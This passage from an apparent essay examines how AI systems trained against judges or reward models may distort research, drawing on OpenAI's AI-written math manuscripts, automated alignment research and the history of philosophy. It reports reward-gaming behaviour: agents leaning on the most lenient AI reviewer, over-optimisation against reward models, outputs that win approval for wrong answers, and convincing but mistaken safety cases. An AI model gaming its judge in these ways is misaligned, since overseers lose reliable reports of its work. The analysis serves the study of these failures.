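Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that depended on an argument with a sign error, and it revised 14 others (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch). As with Church's proof against Ayer, the mistake could be established without relying on readers' opinions. Some of the results may be very important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human with the result on the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal (quoted in Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

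Lean can't check whether a theorem is new, or whether anyone can learn from its proof. Scientific American reports that the key step in another proof, by OpenAI's model Astra, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this weakness on a huge scale. If he is right, solving open problems remains a poor guide to understanding even when a strict check makes the results much more likely to be true.

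In *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, it also matters whether a computer or an experiment can check the work or only people can judge it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about automating the parts that experiments or formal methods can check. He hopes that a great deal of this work would help people automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that he underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If the commenter is right, even the checkable part depends on judgements that nobody can check.

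Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria and that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. AI agents with no intention of deceiving anyone could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a system is safe. The argument depends on human errors being systematic, because random ones would tend to cancel out. The history of philosophy suggests what some of these systematic errors might be, and each leads to a prediction about AI.

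### Longer repair loops

In the three decades between Gettier's paper and Zagzebski's recipe, philosophers had to think of each new case, write it up and get it published. A language model can write a hundred cases and a hundred amended definitions in an afternoon. If the judge scores a definition by how many known cases it gets right, adding a clause will nearly always raise the score, and there is little reason not to add one. Systems trained this way should therefore go through more rounds of repair than philosophers did and end up with longer definitions. The agent that revised its paper ten times without changing its approach behaved a little like this.

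But speed might also shorten the loop of failed definitions and patches. A system that has seen a hundred definitions fail has about as much evidence as Zagzebski had, and might produce the general argument the same day. It also has no reputation tied to an earlier definition and no career to advance by publishing another reply. Perhaps most important, developers can change what they reward, for example by giving the highest score to a proof that no patch of a certain kind can work. No single person could have changed the rewards for epistemologists.

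To test the prediction, researchers would need an invented concept, because language models' training data already includes discussions of Gettier. They could write a definition knowing that no added clause of a certain kind can fix it, then count how many repairs a system tries before it explains why all repairs of that kind fail. If a system trained for approval gives that explanation after no more repairs than it needed before that training, the prediction is wrong.

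### Problems that suit the judge

In Dennett's story about chmess, the student Jones takes up a topic because her professor can see that she is good at it. Similarly, an AI system that chooses its own questions and earns rewards for its answers could tend to choose questions on which the judge reliably gives high scores. These would probably be questions with established positions and familiar objections, whether or not anybody needs the answers.

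The need for a dependable reward already affects which problems people give to AI. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues started with 185 dilemmas and kept the 156 for which a logic program confirmed that nobody could fulfil both duties. They feared that the model could otherwise win with an easy compromise. The precaution was sensible, but a compromise is often the best answer to a real moral conflict, and their model was not trained to find one.

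AI systems may also have begun to choose their own questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not comment. Some of the questions seemed odd to the mathematicians because the answers contradicted what experts had believed. Such questions would be surprising from a system optimised for a judge's approval.

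Users choose the questions that most AI systems answer, and few of those users are philosophers. A chatbot may get more questions from outsiders in an hour than a philosophy journal gets in a century. This is the best reason to doubt the prediction, but it applies less to training, where developers choose the questions and outsiders see the answers only if someone arranges it.

A test could give a system a list that mixes neat puzzles from journals with untidy questions from doctors, judges and parents. Researchers would record which ones it chose to write about before and after training it to win philosophers' approval. The prediction fails if the share of untidy questions among its choices stays the same or rises.

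### Narrower claims

Training could strengthen the advantage narrow papers have with cautious referees, because each round builds on the last. Suppose, as before, that each contestable claim carries a 10% risk of rejection, so that one-claim drafts pass a single judge 90% of the time and ten-claim drafts 35%. A system starts by writing equal numbers of both, and in each round its developers train it to match the mix of drafts that passed. After one round, 72% of its drafts make a single claim, and after five rounds, 99% do. In a profession, one round might take a generation of hiring and retirement, but developers could run five in a few weeks.

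The evidence is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied narrowed their claims when reviewers criticised them, but the model that judged its own moral arguments gave firmer verdicts and made fewer concessions. The most likely explanation is that the judges had different tasks. A reviewer who lists a single paper's faults gives its author a reason to remove whatever attracted criticism, whereas a judge who chooses between two arguments may prefer the bolder one. So the prediction is plausible for judges who work like journal referees, but probably false for judges who compare arguments.

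Developers can also reward ambition directly, for example by giving points for each substantial claim. By contrast, a journal editor can ask referees to be open to ambitious work but can't control how they read it. The danger is that a system rewarded this way will make too many claims. Readers who don't know which texts came from which version could easily test the prediction that training against a referee-like judge reduces contestable claims, by counting those claims per thousand words before and after training.

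### What happens when the judge changes

After new editors arrived at the *Philosophical Review*, speculative papers fell from about half of what it published to less than a tenth. An AI developer can replace a judge much faster, by training a new reward model. The system's output would very likely change too, since training is meant to make output follow the judge. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues looked at the stylistic features that had changed and that clearly affected an argument's chance of winning, and found that 82% of them had moved in the direction that won more often.

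A more interesting prediction is that a system's philosophical conclusions would also shift towards the judge's preferences, without any new argument to explain the change. So far the evidence concerns style. In the same experiment, the shift towards "must" and "should" was similar whichever ethical theory the model had to defend. Kantian vocabulary even became slightly less common when the model argued as a Kantian. But the researchers assigned the theory, so the model could not change its position.

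Judges can differ without anyone intending it. The small model's overall preferences mostly tracked rhetoric, while those of a larger model from the same family mostly tracked logic. A company that replaced one with the other to save money or improve accuracy could change what its systems present as good philosophy without noticing.

The effect might well be larger than it was in philosophy. An idealist rejected by the *Philosophical Review* in 1950 could try *The Review of Metaphysics*, and many philosophers kept their views whatever the journals printed. When developers retrain a widely used model, the change reaches all its users at once, along with any mistakes the judge makes. If several companies rely on the same judge, their customers can't escape those mistakes by switching from one company to another.

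This prediction is easier to test than the historical case because researchers can assign the judges at random. They could train copies of one system against judges who lean towards different philosophical views but are equally good at spotting invalid arguments, then ask every copy the same new questions. If the copies reached the same conclusions at the same rates, that would refute the prediction and suggest that arguments matter more than the judge's taste. Of the four predictions, this one seems the most likely to be right.

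### Remedies, and how to get round them

One remedy for overfitting is to test definitions on *held-out verdicts*, which are verdicts on cases that nobody used to build the definitions. This works well once. But suppose a developer tests twenty definitions, each right about 80% of possible cases, on the same fifty new ones. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will probably score about 90% by luck. If the developer keeps that one and repeats the process with the same cases, the definitions will start to overfit those cases too. A vague definition, such as safety, can also do well because whoever applies it can make it fit the expected verdict. To prevent both problems, developers should use each set of cases only once and have people who don't know the verdicts apply the definitions.

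Another remedy is to subtract points for every added clause, so that a repair must improve the theory enough to offset the penalty. An author could avoid the penalty by packing several clauses into one technical term and defining it elsewhere. The penalty would also lower the score of a theory whose subject really is complicated. Results from a simpler penalty, on answer length, are not encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied systems that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation in these systems, and might have made it worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also penalised long answers, and their model still adopted the style its judge preferred.

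Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared twelve models' judgements of arguments with human judgements. Some models agreed only weakly with Llama-70B, one of the larger ones, but matched the human verdicts about as well as it did. This suggests that their errors differ and that combining the models could be worthwhile. But judges trained on similar text, or on ratings from the same profession, will share some errors however many of them there are. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that using a group of reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but does not eliminate it.

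A system can also exploit whichever judge is easiest to please. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues consulted several AI reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited its recommendation in their final reports. Requiring every judge's approval would prevent this, but it would also make drafts with many claims much less likely to pass, as it does at journals.

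Finally, one could check whether people outside the debate use its ideas, as legal theorists did when they borrowed the idea of sensitivity. Such use is harder to fake than approval, provided it serves a purpose with its own standards of success. Asking outsiders whether they found an argument helpful would not be enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no stake in any academic debate, and training the model still made them more likely to approve wrong answers.

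A company with enough money could also create some of the uptake itself. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results. These events may well help mathematicians, but they will make it harder to tell how much interest the results would have attracted on their own.

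Genuine uptake also takes a long time. About twenty years passed between Prior's first work on the logic of time and Pnueli's proposal to check programs with it. Auditors could wait that long to assess a small sample of AI-written philosophy, but training needs a reward within hours. A developer training on uptake would have to build a model that predicts it, and the system would then optimise for those predictions.
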